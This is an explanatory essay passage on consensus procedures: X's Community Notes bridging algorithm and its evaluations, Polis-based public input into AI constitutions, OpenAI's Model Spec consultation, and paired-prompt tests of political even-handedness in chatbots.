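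The procedure checks whether people endorse a statement, not whether it is true. The system has no fact-checking, so a group with false beliefs may endorse a false statement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly.

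### Notes that opponents find helpful

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, applies a similar idea to millions of judgements. Users write notes to correct or add context to misleading posts, and others rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Under the original rule, a note could appear publicly if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. A note rated by 90 Democrats and 10 Republicans would meet that threshold if all the Democrats and none of the Republicans rated it helpful.

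In February 2022 the company, then called Twitter, switched to bridging-based ranking, which favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with each other. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it works. The system predicts user u's rating of note n as

rating = m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here m is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how generously the user rates notes. The terms fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which the system works out from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the user and the note are on the same side. The remaining term, iₙ, is how helpful people find the note beyond what their viewpoints and generosity explain, and the note appears if iₙ is at least 0.40.

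When the system fits these numbers to the ratings, it penalises large values of iₙ five times as heavily as large values of f. It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to the note's helpfulness. In the example with 100 raters, viewpoint explains the whole pattern, so iₙ would stay low.

Outsiders can check the procedure because X publishes the ratings and the code. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings by about 1.07 million people. In an earlier test on less data, they compared pairs of one published and one rejected note, and their estimate of iₙ was higher for the published note in 99.3% of pairs.

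Andreou and Sirivianos also found that the main scale of viewpoints, from left to right, doesn't fully capture how raters differ. There is a second scale, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those near the middle of the second scale, but only 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. Whether a note should have to bridge both divides is a choice about the procedure that the ratings can't settle.

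The original system also dropped people whose ratings matched its provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. This and related filters removed about half of all raters. The aim was to exclude careless or malicious users, but such a filter can also exclude the persistent dissenters who Peter thinks should be heard.

Many of the notes concern facts, so Community Notes is often an imperfect procedure in Rawls's sense, and we can ask, as Estlund does, whether it gets good results. Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked at Twitter, tested several algorithms in a survey of 7,387 users. Notes chosen by the bridging method made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 22% for the old rule. The 41% figure is probably too high, because the researchers used the same survey to pick the best algorithm. In a later survey of 15,935 users, the reduction was 26%.

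For *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from before the switch and 80 from after it. The later notes scored higher on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Raters also divided less clearly into two camps after the switch, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Other changes on the platform may explain some of this.

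The system's biggest weakness is how much it leaves unlabelled. X publishes only about 11% of notes. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined 189 posts containing false claims about the US midterm elections and found notes on only 13. One post without a note said that New York and California had made it illegal to ask voters for identification. That is simply false, but even a correct note needs approval from people who usually disagree with each other, and it may not get enough ratings.

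People on both sides accept the published notes, though not equally. In the later survey, nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. In the earlier survey, switching from the old rule raised perceived helpfulness by about 10 points among Republicans and 3 among Democrats.

Eight AI bots now write half of the notes, according to a headline on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. Bots can draft corrections quickly, but they can't speed up agreement between people who distrust each other. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, an essay by the developer of another bot, warns that an accurate, neutrally worded note may still fail to win over the raters.

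### Public input into rules for AI

AI developers have used public procedures to help decide how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a chatbot, a list of principles that a model uses in training to criticise and compare answers. In the project, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants voted on each other's statements and could add their own through an online tool, Polis. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

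Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. To score a statement, it multiplies the share of each group that agrees, with a small correction for groups that cast few votes. Suppose one group has 900 people and another has 100. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second agree with a statement, it has 84% support overall but scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement with 60% support in each group scores 0.36 and ranks higher.

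The researchers turned high-scoring statements into principles and trained a model on them. Statements that put the common good above individual liberty did not qualify, and neither did statements that put liberty first, so the procedure left out this long-standing political dispute rather than settling it. The researchers also had to remove duplicates, reword statements and choose a minimum score.

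About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test and did about as well at maths and language tasks. These results show that public input need not make a model worse. The evaluation relied on benchmarks and other people's ratings, so it didn't test whether the 1,000 participants would accept the model as following their principles.

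In 2025, OpenAI consulted the public on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to questions on contested topics and explained their choices. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, then looked for places where the two rankings differed. It turned these differences into proposals and adopted some of them. It declined to loosen its limits on tailored political content, citing the risk of large-scale persuasion aimed at individuals.

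OpenAI reported that participants mostly agreed with the existing document. But the participants were judging particular answers, and the company still decided which changes to make. As with a council's consultation, outsiders can check that the company published its reasons, but not how willing it was to change its mind. No court enforces the standard in OpenAI's case.

### Treating opposing requests alike

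Developers also need to know whether a model favours one side in politics. Testing this directly would require knowing the correct view on abortion or taxes. Some developers instead check whether the model treats opposing requests alike.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. One prompt in a pair might ask for an essay arguing that Democratic health policy is better, and the other for an essay arguing that Republican policy is. An LLM judge reads both answers and decides whether they show similar depth, evidence and willingness to help. By this measure Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. A model could pass by refusing every request, so Anthropic reports refusals separately. The company has continued to publish results for models released in 2026.

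The judge in the main test was a Claude model. When Anthropic tried GPT-5 as the judge, it agreed with the Claude judge on 92% of pairs, while human raters agreed with each other on 85%. This makes it less likely that the Claude judge favoured Anthropic's models. But models may apply a similar standard of balance that many people would reject.

OpenAI's test for political bias, published in October 2025, covers 100 topics with about 500 prompts, ranging from liberal to conservative and from neutral to emotionally charged. A model scores each answer for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than the company's earlier models. It also found that charged liberal prompts made answers less objective than charged conservative prompts did.

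Critics object that neutrality is contested too. In a 2025 paper, Jillian Fisher and colleagues argue that true political neutrality is impossible for AI, though developers can approximate it. One difficulty is deciding which requests are opposites. Pairing Democrats with Republicans leaves out libertarians, socialists and most of the world's parties, much as a single scale hides some of the disagreements on X.

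Equal treatment can also mislead when the evidence is unequal. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that rent caps reduce building, and another asks for one arguing that they don't. If most good studies support one side, two equally convincing essays would give one reader a false impression. An AI developer could reasonably ask a model to help both users equally willingly, but not to write both essays with equal confidence. There is no such evidence on whether affordability matters more than future supply, so equal treatment is easier to defend for essays on that question.

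The tests are still useful, because a model that writes a persuasive essay for one party and a reluctant paragraph for the other has a fault that both parties can recognise. Anthropic has also released its prompts and its instructions to the judge, so someone who thinks a pair of prompts is lopsided can rewrite it and run the test again.
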